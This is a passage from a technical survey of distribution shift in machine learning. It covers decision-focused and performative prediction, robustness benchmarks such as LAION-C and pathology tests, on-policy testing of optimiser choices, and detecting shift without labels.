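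PEAR did better than the other decision-focused methods in the new direction, perhaps because of its design. Lee and colleagues prove that, for a smooth problem whose active constraints stay the same, the gradient of the regret is the forecast error ĉ − c without the parts that cannot affect the decision. For instance, an investor's portfolio shares must add up to 1, so overrating every stock by the same amount does not change the portfolio. If three equally risky, uncorrelated stocks have forecast errors of 3, 1 and 2 points, the gradient is proportional to 1, −1 and 0, whereas squared error would correct all three forecasts. For linear problems such as the grid, PEAR adds back a small amount of the removed error, which may help keep its cost forecasts usable for other trips.

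The constraints determine which forecast errors are harmless. If a ban on short-selling (betting that a stock will fall) holds a stock's share at zero, a small error in its forecast has no effect on the portfolio and drops out of the gradient. Without the ban, the same error can change the portfolio. In Lee and colleagues' experiment with stocks from the S&P 100 index, PEAR had the lowest regret under the ban, at 85% against 91% for squared error. When investors could hold short positions of up to 10% in any stock, squared error did best, at 120% against PEAR's 124%. At a limit of 100%, squared error had a regret of 138% and PEAR 153%, while the two other decision-focused methods exceeded 160%. All these forecasts were poor, and short-selling can also worsen the optimiser's curse because it allows larger bets on the errors.

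The results were mixed in a third task, choosing the most valuable items that fit in a knapsack. The models trained with a capacity of half the items' total weight. At degree 8, training on squared error led to more regret than four of the five decision-focused methods when the capacity fell to 30%, but less than four of them when it rose to 90%. PEAR was the best method at both capacities at that degree, but SPO+ beat it at the 30% capacity for degrees 2 and 4.

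Lee and colleagues ran each experiment only five times, and two of the three tasks used artificial data. Even so, the loss from a change of direction was too large and consistent to be due to chance. An engineer who learns of new constraints can retrain on the old data, which are still valid. But someone who can't retrain the model, or who wants to use one forecast for several decisions, has good reason to prefer squared error.

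### Forecasts in changing conditions

In practice, the relation between features and costs may change as well. In *Online Decision-Focused Learning*, Capitaine, Haddouche and colleagues (2025) study a planner who, in each round, sees the features, predicts the costs, acts, learns the true costs and updates the model. Both the distribution of the features and their relation to the costs may change from round to round. The researchers smooth the decision so that it has a useful gradient. For one algorithm, they prove that the average excess cost over the best single model in hindsight falls towards zero over time. For a second, they prove a bound against a comparator that may change every round, which is a more demanding standard. The proofs assume that near-ties between the best and next-best decisions are rare. On a simulated knapsack problem, both algorithms beat online versions of squared-error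 training and of the earlier decision-focused approach behind SPO+.

The planner can also keep the forecasting model unchanged and rely on it less. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Task Assignment Under Distribution Shifts* (Garces, Castro and colleagues, 2026) describes such a planner for robots that run errands in a hospital. It samples possible future requests from a forecast and simulates how each assignment would affect the robots' ability to serve them. When recent requests differ from the forecast, it gives the predicted requests less weight. It can also take back jobs that a robot has not started, in case a bad forecast influenced the original assignment. In a case study with real nursing requests from a Boston hospital, it shortened waits, especially the longest ones, compared with four simpler planners.

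The hospital's patients need the same help whatever the planner predicts. In other settings, the forecast itself changes what happens.

### Predictions that change the outcome

A bank that predicts a high risk of default charges the customer more interest, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, call such predictions performative because acting on them changes the data. The system causes this shift, so it is not external. It also differs from the optimiser-induced shift in a protein search, where choosing a sequence does not change its fitness.

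Some performative effects are easy to model. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) points out that a bank could predict the risk of default at each interest rate. Applicants who change their finances to get a better score are harder to deal with. In a credit simulation by Perdomo and colleagues, applicants adjust features such as their number of open credit lines by an amount proportional to the weight the model gives each one. Their likelihood of repaying stays the same, so the relation between features and repayment changes and the model becomes less accurate.

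Economists recognised the general problem much earlier. In 1976 Robert Lucas argued that the relations in an economic model partly reflect how people expect the government to behave. A new policy changes those expectations, so a model fitted under the old policy can mispredict the effects of the new one. Past data might show, for example, that unemployment is low when inflation is high. If a government raises inflation to create jobs, workers and firms may come to expect it and set wages accordingly, and the extra jobs disappear. Many economists responded to this argument, now known as the Lucas critique, by trying to model the preferences and constraints behind people's choices, which they hoped would stay the same under a new policy.

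### Stable and optimal models

Perdomo and colleagues describe people's reactions with a distribution map, D(θ), which gives the distribution of the data after someone deploys a model with parameters θ. They don't need to explain why people react as they do. The expected loss of a deployed model on the data it brings about is its performative risk:

PR(θ) = E_{z∼D(θ)}[ℓ(z; θ)].

This leads to two different ideas of a good model:

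- A model is performatively stable if no other model has a lower expected loss on the data that this model brings about. Retraining on those data returns the same model.
- A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk, where each candidate faces the data that it would itself bring about.

A biased coin shows the difference. Let a feature X be +1 or −1, and let the chance of heads be ½ + μX + εθX. The model predicts ½ + θX, and its loss is the squared error. The constant μ is the coin's own dependence on X, and ε is the strength of the effect of the prediction. If someone has deployed θ, the best fit to the resulting data is μ + εθ. A stable model must equal this value, so θ = μ/(1 − ε). For the optimal model, working out the expected loss gives

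PR(θ) = ¼ − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ²,

which is lowest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). The table uses μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.3.

| Model | θ | Predicted chance of heads when X = 1 | Actual chance | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted before any deployment | 0.10 | 60% | 63% | 0.234 |
| Stable | 0.14 | 64.3% | 64.3% | 0.230 |
| Optimal | 0.25 | 75% | 67.5% | 0.225 |

The stable model predicts the chances exactly. The optimal model exaggerates them and still has a lower loss, because its exaggeration makes the coin more predictable. Retraining the optimal model would give θ = 0.175, and further retraining would lead to the stable model.

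Stable models are easier to recognise than optimal ones. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that data from a single deployment are enough to check whether a model is stable, while checking whether it is optimal requires knowing how people would react to every other model.

Performative risk also measures only prediction error, which may not be what the owner cares about. Some American school districts predict which pupils are unlikely to graduate in order to help them. If the help works and a pupil with a low predicted chance graduates, the district has achieved its aim even though the prediction was wrong.

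### When retraining settles down

The usual response to a shift is to retrain on the latest data, and retraining changes the data again. Perdomo and colleagues prove that this process converges to a single stable model under three conditions:

- The loss is strongly convex, which means that it curves upwards in θ at least as much as a quadratic with second derivative γ.
- The gradient of the loss is smooth, so that it changes at most β times as fast as the parameters or the data.
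- The distribution map has a sensitivity ε below γ/β. A sensitivity of ε means that moving the parameters by some distance moves the distribution by at most ε times as much, measured by how far one would have to shift the probability on average.

Each round of retraining then multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ, which is less than 1. If any of the conditions fails, retraining never converges in some cases.

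For example, a town publishes a forecast θ of the number of visitors to its market, in hundreds. A higher forecast attracts more stallholders, who attract more visitors, so the mean number of visitors is 10 + εθ. With squared error, β and γ are equal, so the condition is ε < 1. Each retraining sets the new forecast to the mean that followed the previous forecast.

| Deployment | Forecast, ε = 0.5 | Mean outcome | Forecast, ε = 1.2 | Mean outcome |
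|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 | 22 |
| 2 | 15 | 17.5 | 22 | 36.4 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 18.75 | 36.4 | 53.7 |
| 10 | 19.98 | 19.99 | 259.6 | 321.5 |

With ε = 0.5, repeated retraining brings the forecast to 20, because 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20. With ε = 1.2, the forecast diverges, although a real market could not sustain that growth for long. If the town froze the forecast at 10, the error would stay at 5 in the first case and 12 in the second. Retraining removes the error in the first case but increases it by a fifth every round in the second, where the town would do better to keep its model fixed.

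If the spread of the outcomes doesn't depend on the forecast, the stable forecast of 20 is also optimal, because the town can reduce its loss only by being right on average. In the coin example, the stable and optimal models differed because the prediction also changed how random the outcome was. If the loss is strongly convex, Perdomo and colleagues show that the distance between any stable model and any optimal one is at most 2Lε/γ, where L is the fastest rate at which the loss changes with the data, so a stable model is nearly optimal when people react only weakly.

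### Stability without conditions on people's reactions

The sensitivity condition rules out sudden jumps, which occur whenever an organisation acts on a cutoff. For example, a school might help only pupils whose predicted chance of graduating is below a certain level. In an extreme case, the outcome is 1 if the forecast is at most ½ and 0 otherwise, so no single forecast is stable. A forecast of 0 leads to an outcome of 1, retraining changes the forecast to 1, the outcome becomes 0, and the cycle repeats.

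Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, remove the condition by letting the owner choose at random among several models. They consider online algorithms, which repeatedly deploy a model, observe an outcome and update. An algorithm's regret after *T* rounds is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single model for the same data, chosen in hindsight. A no-regret algorithm is one whose average regret per round falls to zero, even if an opponent picks each round's data after seeing the model. The guarantee therefore holds however people react to the model.

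Farina and Perdomo prove that a random choice among the *T* deployed models is stable to within the average regret. This holds because the deployed models' average loss on the observed data exceeds that of any fixed alternative by at most the average regret. The observed data differ from what each model would produce on average only by chance, and these differences average out to zero.

In many cases, the owner only has to retrain on all past data instead of the latest round. If the loss is strongly convex, the average regret then falls roughly as log(*T*)/*T*. In the cutoff example, the forecasts become 0, 1, ½, ⅔, ½, ⅗ and so on, approaching the optimal forecast of ½. The same proof covers several organisations whose forecasts affect one another. With a slightly different definition of stability, it also covers people who react to the whole history of models.

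Farina and Perdomo's notion of stability does not guarantee optimality, because it compares the deployed models with alternatives on the data the deployed models produced, not on the data the alternatives would have produced. They note that stable solutions can even have the highest possible performative risk.

The coin example can show this too. Suppose the coin has no bias of its own (μ = 0), ε = 0.8, and θ can lie anywhere between −0.5 and 0.5. Each retraining multiplies θ by 0.8, so the model settles at θ = 0 and always predicts 50%. The performative risk, ¼ − 0.6θ², is highest there, at 0.25. At θ = 0.5, it is 0.10. A random choice between θ = 0.5 and θ = −0.5 also counts as stable and has a loss of 0.10, so the best and the worst solutions are both stable. An owner whose model has settled at θ = 0 sees only fair coin tosses, and every other model looks worse on those data.

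## Measuring performance on shifted data

A labelled test directly measures how well a system performs under new conditions by comparing the model's predictions with true outcomes under those conditions. Data from the conditions the system already meets cannot show this. Before looking at any results, testers have to decide on the reference data, the shifted data, the metric, and the information that anyone may use to choose between versions of the model.

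### What a labelled test must fix

The reference data are usually held-out records from the training distribution, and the model's error on them is the baseline. The error may be higher on the shifted data because of the shift, or because the new cases are harder to predict. Stanley-Clamp, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *No Epoch Like the Present*, separate the two causes by dividing the model's error on the shifted data by the error of a model trained on data of that kind. Suppose a model trained on the umbrella shop's winter records misses by 10 umbrellas on winter days and 20 on summer days, so its error doubles. If a model trained on summer records misses by 16 on summer days, the ratio is only 20/16 = 1.25.

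The choice of shifted data can affect which model performs best. In *CNS-Bench*, Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to add snow and other changes to pictures in gradually increasing amounts. The ranking of more than 40 classifiers depended on both the kind of change and its severity. Gradual changes also let testers find a picture's failure point, the smallest change at which the classifier mislabels the picture.

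Accuracy and perplexity can rank models differently. Perplexity heavily penalises giving the correct answer a low probability, so a single confident mistake can dominate it, whereas accuracy counts every mistake equally. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) compares versions of a model saved during training. The version with the highest accuracy on shifted data had one of the worst perplexities.

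An average can hide a group of cases on which the model fails. Suppose a classifier is right on 95% of images from region A and 60% from region B, and 90% of the test images come from A. Its average accuracy is 91.5%, but this falls to 77.5% if the two regions become equally common. The average can't fall below the worst-group accuracy, 60%, for any mix of the regions, as long as accuracy within each region stays the same. Worst-group accuracy is harder to estimate than the average, because the worst group is often small and because the lowest of several noisy estimates is too low on average.

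*Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) gives an extreme case from ColoredMNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits whose colour is a clue to the label. Standard training methods do well in the two domains where colour usually indicates the correct label, but badly in the third, where it usually indicates the wrong one.

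The last choice is how to select a model. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) argues that a training method is incomplete without a rule for choosing among its versions. Suppose a researcher trains 50 versions, each with a true accuracy of 70% under shift, and reports the best score on 1,000 shifted images. If the chance errors are independent, that score will average about 73%. Choosing this way also uses labels from the shifted data, which may not be available before deployment. Information can also leak in through pretraining, and *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) points out that the usual definition of domain generalization does not address pretrained weights.

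### From ImageNet-C to LAION-C

For years, researchers trained and tested image classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. ImageNet-C (2019) adds noise, blur, simulated weather and digital artefacts to ImageNet's test pictures at five levels of severity. Many models that classify clean photographs accurately lose accuracy on the corrupted ones. ImageNetV2 (2019) is a new test set whose makers closely followed the original collection procedure. Models were still less accurate on it than on the original test set, so even small, unintended differences between datasets can reduce accuracy.

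WILDS, a later collection, showed that models also lose accuracy under shifts from real applications. Its tests include wildlife photographs from new cameras, tissue images from a new hospital, and satellite images from later years. The score for the satellite images is the accuracy in the worst region.

Models trained on huge numbers of web pictures have already seen blurred and noisy photographs, so ImageNet-C is no longer out-of-distribution for them. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) introduced a replacement with six artificial distortions that are rare even on the web. One rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of other photographs, and another covers it with small patches of other photographs. The researchers applied each distortion at five strengths to 273 pictures in each of 16 everyday categories, and tested 58 vision models. In a laboratory, 19 people also classified distorted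 pictures after viewing each one for 2.5 seconds. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the five strengths.

| Distortion | Average person | Best person | Best model overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8 | 58.0 | 48.8 |
| Vertical lines | 43.6 | 55.3 | 53.6 |
| Digital glitches | 71.0 | 78.7 | 70.8 |
| Light and dark checkerboard | 53.1 | 63.4 | 97.2 |
| Geometric shapes | 34.3 | 40.4 | 81.0 |
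| Patches of other pictures | 29.1 | 35.7 | 53.4 |
| Average | 47.0 | 55.2 | 67.5 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the best models now match or outperform the best human observers. The averages support this, but the best model's lead comes entirely from the last three distortions. The best person did better on each of the first three and would have scored higher on a benchmark with only those.

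The models may also succeed for reasons that would not help on other data. At the highest strength, the shapes and patches hide more than 90% of the object, and Li and colleagues think the models use what remains of the background. Relying on the background would fail for an object in an unusual place.

Li and colleagues also trained one model on the benchmark's own distortions. Its average accuracy rose from 57% to 88%, so most of the distorted pictures still contain enough information to classify them. The result also shows that a benchmark can stop measuring robustness to unfamiliar distortions once its distortions enter the training data.

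### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained many different models on the same data and plotted each one's accuracy on shifted data against its accuracy on reference data. For many shifts, the points lay close to a straight line. The researchers first rescaled both accuracies with the probit function Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. The line then has the form

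Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) = a + b Φ⁻¹(reference accuracy).

For 219 ImageNet models tested on ImageNetV2, the line relating accuracy on the original test set to accuracy on the shifted one explained 99.6% of the variation. For models tested on CIFAR-10, another image collection, changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the corresponding line but not off it.

A model above the line is more accurate on shifted data than its reference accuracy predicts. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) defines effective robustness as the accuracy on shifted data minus the accuracy that the line predicts. If the line has a = −0.5 and b = 1, and model B has a reference accuracy of 80%, then Φ⁻¹(0.80) = 0.84 and the line gives 0.84 − 0.5 = 0.34 for the shifted data, which corresponds to an accuracy of 63.4%.

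| Model | Reference accuracy | Predicted under shift | Actual under shift | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 78.3% | 78% | −0.3 points |
| B | 80% | 63.4% | 70% | +6.6 points |

Model B has the higher effective robustness, but A is still the better choice because it is right more often on the shifted data. The 2020 paper therefore adds a second measure, relative robustness, which is the change in shifted accuracy due to an intervention. If robustness training had turned A into B, the relative robustness would be 70 − 78 = −8 points. A useful intervention should improve both measures, which few models had done at the time.

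### When the line fails

The line is an empirical regularity, and it does not hold under some shifts. When Miller and colleagues trained models to detect tumours in tissue images, those with 95% accuracy at familiar hospitals scored between about 50% and 95% at a new one. On a two-way choice, 50% is no better than guessing. Averaging ten training runs of each model did not remove the spread. Reference accuracy is almost useless for choosing among such models, but a researcher who uses the new hospital's labels to choose can pick one that looks excellent. The line also fit less well for some artificial corruptions, such as random noise, and on the wildlife photographs pretrained models followed a different line from the others.

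Spurious correlations, clues that predict the label only because of a bias in the data, can turn the linear relation between reference accuracy and accuracy under shift into a curve. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) reports a moon-shaped relation with such correlations. It also notes that where the relation is linear, agreement among models can help estimate accuracy without labels. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) reports that the relation can even reverse on real data. The model with the best reference accuracy then tends to do badly under shift.

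*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) identifies one set of conditions under which models with higher accuracy on the original data can have lower accuracy on shifted data. The training data contain wrong labels, the model memorises them, and there are many irrelevant or spurious features. To memorise a wrong label, a model has to use incidental details of that example, so it gives a little weight to many features unrelated to the task. A shift can change these features so that their effects add up. Suppose the model classifies a case correctly by a margin of 1, and the shift in each irrelevant feature lowers the score by 0.05 on average. Ten such features leave a margin of 0.5, but 40 lower the score by 2 and make the answer wrong.

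Researchers trained more than 400 models on satellite images in which the region was a spurious clue to the label. Among models that fitted every training label at a label-noise rate of 50%, those with higher reference accuracy tended to have lower shifted accuracy. This relation was reversed without the noise, and also for models that had not memorised the noisy labels, for instance because training stopped early. In a simulated linear problem, a larger noisy dataset raised reference accuracy but lowered shifted accuracy, because it contained more wrong labels to memorise.

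### Climate emulators beyond the historical record

Climate emulators imitate slow physical simulations of the climate using a fraction of the computation. People use them to study a warmer future, so the task involves a distribution shift. In *Assessing the Robustness of Climate Foundation Models under No-Analog Distribution Shifts*, Agana Navarro, Wolf and colleagues (2026) trained three emulators on simulated data for 1850–2014 and tested them on simulations up to 2100, under one pathway with strong emission cuts and one with very high emissions. The table gives the change in error under high emissions, relative to held-out historical data, for emulators of two physical climate models.

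| Emulator | Temperature error | Precipitation error |
|---|---|---|
| U-Net | −3.9% and −2.7% | +7.2% and +4.7% |
| ConvLSTM | −4.6% and −3.4% | +6.7% and +3.5% |
| ClimaX | +8.2% and +6.3% | +8.4% and +6.9% |

With strong emission cuts, precipitation errors rose by only 1.9% to 4.8%. ClimaX, which had already been trained on many climate simulations, had the largest relative increases but the lowest errors throughout. The more accurate of models A and B also had the larger drop in performance.

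These modest increases are weak evidence of robustness. The emulators had errors of about 0.8 to 1.1, compared with 0.2 to 0.3 for the best emulators, and performed this poorly even on the historical data, so they had little accuracy to lose. Some temperature errors fell, which also suggests that future temperatures were easier to predict. A percentage change in error cannot distinguish easier data from robustness.

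Stanley-Clamp and colleagues' error ratio addresses the second problem. They used the seasons as a stand-in for climate change and trained 336 emulators of small-scale processes such as clouds, each on one season in one region. They then tested each emulator on the other three seasons, which gave 1,008 results. Across regions and model designs, the ratio tended to rise with the distance between the training and test data.

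To check whether a seasonal test can stand in for a test on a changed climate, up to 200 simpler networks per region were trained in two ways. One used the cooler season for training and the warmer season for testing, and the other used 1979–1988 for training and 2019–2025 for testing. In three of four regions, designs that did better on one test also tended to do better on the other. A seasonal test can therefore help rank emulators, but it does not show how much worse they will perform in a future climate.

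### Pathology models across hospitals

Hospitals stain and scan tissue differently. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) shows samples of the same biological class that are much more purple from one centre than from another. A pathology foundation model is a large network trained on many tissue images to turn an image into a list of numerical features. A hospital can train a small classifier on those features for its own task.

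Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, tested twelve such models and two older networks on four datasets. They measured the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen tumour image receives a higher score than a randomly chosen image without a tumour. They grouped similar images into clusters and held out whole clusters, rather than dividing the images at random as an ordinary test does, so the test images looked unlike the training images.

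The average AUC fell by 0.02 on the least affected dataset and 0.23 on the most affected. The strongest models lost about 0.07, while some weaker ones lost up to 0.36. The drop of 0.23 is partly due to a poor baseline, because images from the same patient could appear in both the training data and the ordinary test data for that dataset.

*Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) describes PathoROB, a benchmark that uses images from 34 medical centres. Its robustness index measures whether a model's features place an image closer to others of the same biological class or to others from the same centre. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) cites an evaluation of 20 models with robustness scores from 0.463 to 0.877, none of them fully robust. It also cites an evaluation in which the medical centre could be predicted with 93–99% accuracy from the features of nine of ten models.

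Further training can reduce this dependence. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports that this fine-tuning raised the robustness index of every model tested, by 0.048 to 0.366. But the index only describes how a model arranges images, so a hospital still needs to measure diagnostic errors on its own slides.

### Tests on the optimiser's own choices

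The climate, hospital and image benchmarks all miss optimiser-induced shift, because their inputs do not depend on what the model scores highly.

Yajnik and colleagues used an optimiser to find the noise, blur or staining that increased a model's loss the most. Such a test may not reveal the failures that occur when a system searches for inputs the model scores highly.

The test inputs therefore have to come from the optimiser that the system will use. Researchers in reinforcement learning call data on-policy when they come from the policy under study, and the same name suits this kind of test:

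1. Freeze the model and run the optimiser with the settings planned for deployment.
2. Save its choices at several stages, from no optimisation to the full amount.
3. Draw a random sample of the choices at each stage and measure their true value by a method that played no part in the training or the search, such as an experiment or new human ratings.
4. Compare the average proxy score with the average true value at each stage.

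The unoptimised choices are the reference data, and the optimised ones are the shifted data. The metrics are the true value and its difference from the proxy score. An owner who uses the results to decide how far to optimise needs fresh measurements to estimate the true value at that point, or the optimiser's curse will again bias the estimate upwards.

The umbrella shop could run such a test by letting its program raise the price in steps, with several days at each price.

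| Price (euros) | Predicted takings | Actual takings |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 912 | 900 |
| 16 | 1,088 | 880 |
| 20 | 1,200 | 600 |
| 25 | 1,250 | 250 |

The error is already clear at 16 euros, so the owner can stop before trying the prices that would lose her the most money. Gao and colleagues use the same design when they plot gold score against KL divergence, but with a gold model instead of measurement. Singh's tests of trained policies in a physics model and the trials on real robots are on-policy tests of the final stage.

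New measurements can be expensive, especially when testing for rare harms. If one choice in 100 is harmful, it takes about 300 random tests to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful choice. Inverse probability weighting can estimate performance from old records instead, if past decisions overlap enough with the new ones. Results hold only for the model and optimiser tested, because a wider search, a longer run or a refitted model can lead to different choices.

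## Detecting shift without labels

A labelled test needs true outcomes, but a system in use often makes its predictions long before the outcomes are known. A lender, for example, may wait years to learn who repays a loan. Until then, anyone monitoring the system has only the new inputs, the frozen model and the old records.

Monitoring methods address three questions: whether the population of inputs has changed, whether one input is unusual, and whether the model has become less accurate. The umbrella shop is an example of how the answers can differ. Its forecast is off by an average of 5 umbrellas on dry days, 20 on wet days and 60 on snowy days, and half the days in its records were wet.

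| Event | Population of inputs | Unusual single days | Average miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | Same | None | 12.5 |
| A year with 80% dry days | Changed | None | 8 |
| A year with 80% wet days | Changed | None | 17 |
| One snowy day in an ordinary year | Almost the same | One | 12.6 |
| A kiosk opens across the street | Same | None | Higher |

Comparing weather records would detect a change in both the dry year and the rainy year. But an owner who took this change as a sign of worse forecasts would be wrong in the dry year, when the forecasts improved. The comparison would also detect no change when the kiosk opened and the forecasts got worse.

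Harmless changes are common in real data too. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared photographs of objects taken from one side with photographs of the same objects taken from the other. Its test correctly detected the difference, but the classifier was no less accurate on the new views. The test also found a difference between the standard training and test images of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The sixes in the training images lean slightly further to the right, which makes no practical difference to the classifier.

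### Testing whether a population has changed

A two-sample test calculates how likely chance alone would be to produce the observed difference between two samples. Such tests lose power on raw images, which consist of thousands of numbers each, so Rabanser and colleagues first reduced each image to a few numbers. The version that worked best overall used the classifier's own outputs:

1. Run the frozen classifier on held-out reference images and on recent images, and record the probability it gives to each of the *K* classes.
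2. For each class, find the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the two samples. This is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic.
3. Calculate the probability of a gap at least that large if both samples came from the same distribution.
4. Report a shift if the smallest of these *K* probabilities is below 0.05/*K*.

Dividing by *K* keeps the false-alarm rate at or below 5%, even though the test has *K* chances to raise an alarm. With 50 images in each sample, a single test detects a shift when the gap exceeds about 0.27. With ten classes, the threshold rises to 0.35, so a gap of 0.3 is no longer detected as a shift. With 500 images in each sample, the ten-class threshold falls to 0.11.

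The researchers applied ten kinds of artificial shift to MNIST and CIFAR-10, including noise, rotation and the removal of images from one class. The table shows the share of shifts each method detected for each number of new images.

| What the test compares | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| The classifier's probabilities | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
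| Outputs of a second classifier, trained to tell old images from new | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The best method detected 54% of large shifts with only 20 images, but needed 10,000 images to detect 54% of small ones. The second classifier was less sensitive, but it could pick out the new images that differed most from the old ones, which is how the researchers noticed the sixes. Testing more often also produces more false alarms. A weekly test with a 5% false-alarm rate produces two or three a year even if nothing changes.

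### Estimating how common an outcome has become

If the only change is in the frequency of the outcomes, the model's predictions also reveal how large the change is. Suppose a clinic's model gives a positive result for 90% of infected patients and 20% of healthy ones, according to held-out records. During an epidemic, 55% of all results are positive. If π is the share of patients who are now infected, then

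0.9π + 0.2(1 − π) = 0.55, so π = (0.55 − 0.2) / (0.9 − 0.2) = 0.5.

Half the patients are infected. The calculation works because, under label shift, infected patients have the same symptoms as before, so a frozen model still gives 90% of them a positive result.

*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) extends the method to any number of classes. Let *C* be the confusion matrix, in which each column shows how the model's predictions are distributed for one true class. If *m* is the vector of predicted class shares in the new data, the new class frequencies π satisfy *C*π = *m*, so π = *C*⁻¹*m*. The method requires label shift, old examples of every class that now occurs, and an invertible *C*, but the model can be biased or inaccurate.

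The clinic can then correct its predictions with Bayes' rule. If 20% of patients were infected before the epidemic, the probability of infection after a positive result was 53% then and is 82% now.

A weak model makes the estimate sensitive to small errors. If the two rates were 55% and 45% instead of 90% and 20%, an error of one point in the share of positive results would move the estimate by ten points. *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* (2022) warns that inverting the matrix can similarly amplify small errors in its entries. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) describes an alternative based on maximum likelihood, which treats the model's predicted probabilities as the true ones and so depends on good calibration.

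No refinement helps with a different kind of shift. Suppose 20% of patients are infected, as before, but new equipment has raised the false-positive rate to 46%. The share of positive results is then 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.46 × 0.8, again about 55%, and the clinic wrongly concludes that half its patients are infected.

### Scores for single inputs

An out-of-distribution detector gives each input a score and flags it if the score passes a threshold. The rationale, according to *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), is that neural networks tend to do well on data like their training data and worse on other data. Most scores are of three types:

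- **Confidence.** The usual score is the highest probability that the classifier gives to any class, and a low value counts as a warning.
- **Distance.** The network turns each input into a list of features before it makes its prediction. The detector measures how far these features lie from those of the training inputs. Mahalanobis distance, (z − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(z − μ), adjusts for the normal spread of each feature. Being 5 units from the centre gives a score of 25 along a feature with standard deviation 1, but only 0.25 along one with standard deviation 10.
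- **Density.** A separate model estimates the probability density of the training inputs, and the detector flags inputs where the density is low.

Researchers usually report the AUROC (the same measure as the AUC in the pathology tests), which here shows how well a detector's scores separate unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. Guessing gives 50%. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compared about 40 methods on image classifiers. It distinguished near cases, which resemble the training images, from far ones, such as textures. The table gives the AUROC, in per cent, for four methods.

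| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 88.0 | 90.7 | 76.0 | 85.2 |
| Distance to nearby training images | 90.6 | 93.0 | 71.1 | 90.2 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 84.2 | 89.7 | 55.4 | 74.3 |
| ASH, which simplifies the network's internal signals | 75.3 | 78.5 | 78.2 | 95.7 |

ASH was the best of the four on ImageNet and the worst on CIFAR-10, so a good result on one dataset doesn't reliably predict a good result on another. Far cases have since become even easier to detect. *Vision Also You Need* (2026) reports an average AUROC of 99.56% on them for a method that uses a multimodal language model.

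These results do not carry over to design surrogates. *MOOD* (Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng, 2026) tested 15 detectors on networks that predict material properties. Each of the 264 tests withheld one kind of material, such as carbides, from training and measured how well the detectors recognised it as unfamiliar. The best detector had an average AUROC of 53.1%.

To find out why, the researchers trained a simple classifier on the networks' features, using labels for unfamiliar materials that a real detector would lack. For refractive index and shear stiffness, this classifier averaged 60% and came close to 100% in some tests, so the features contained information that the detectors missed. For the other three properties, it averaged about 50%. A network may discard details that it doesn't need for its prediction. For example, it can predict a material's resistance to compression from density and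 bond stiffness, and may discard the details of composition. A detector that uses only the network's features cannot recover discarded details. The study did not test ensembles or methods that change the training.

### Unfamiliarity and error

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that these failures are built into the methods. Training does not push a classifier to learn features that its task does not require. They trained one on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tried to detect dogs by Mahalanobis distance. The AUROC was 53.7%, because the features that separate cats from vehicles do not separate cats from dogs.

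Confidence has a different weakness, since it measures how sure a classifier is of its choice among the known classes. Li and colleagues set the confidence threshold so that 95% of ordinary ImageNet pictures passed, but on average more than 60% of unfamiliar pictures passed too. Classifiers were also often unsure about ordinary pictures that contained several objects.

Even the exact density of familiar inputs can be a poor detector of unfamiliar ones. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, familiar inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and unfamiliar inputs a normal distribution with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. The density for familiar inputs is the same at −2 and 2, although unfamiliar inputs are almost all on the right. Flagging low-density inputs gives an AUROC of 86%. Flagging the largest values gives 92%, but choosing that rule requires knowing where unfamiliar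 inputs will appear.

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs can flag correct predictions and miss errors. A classifier may correctly label a blurred photograph of a dog, in which case an alarm would discard a good prediction. Errors also occur on familiar inputs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* gives the example of a model that has failed to learn a traffic sign in its training data. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites several studies in which methods optimised for detecting unfamiliar inputs were generally worse at detecting errors.

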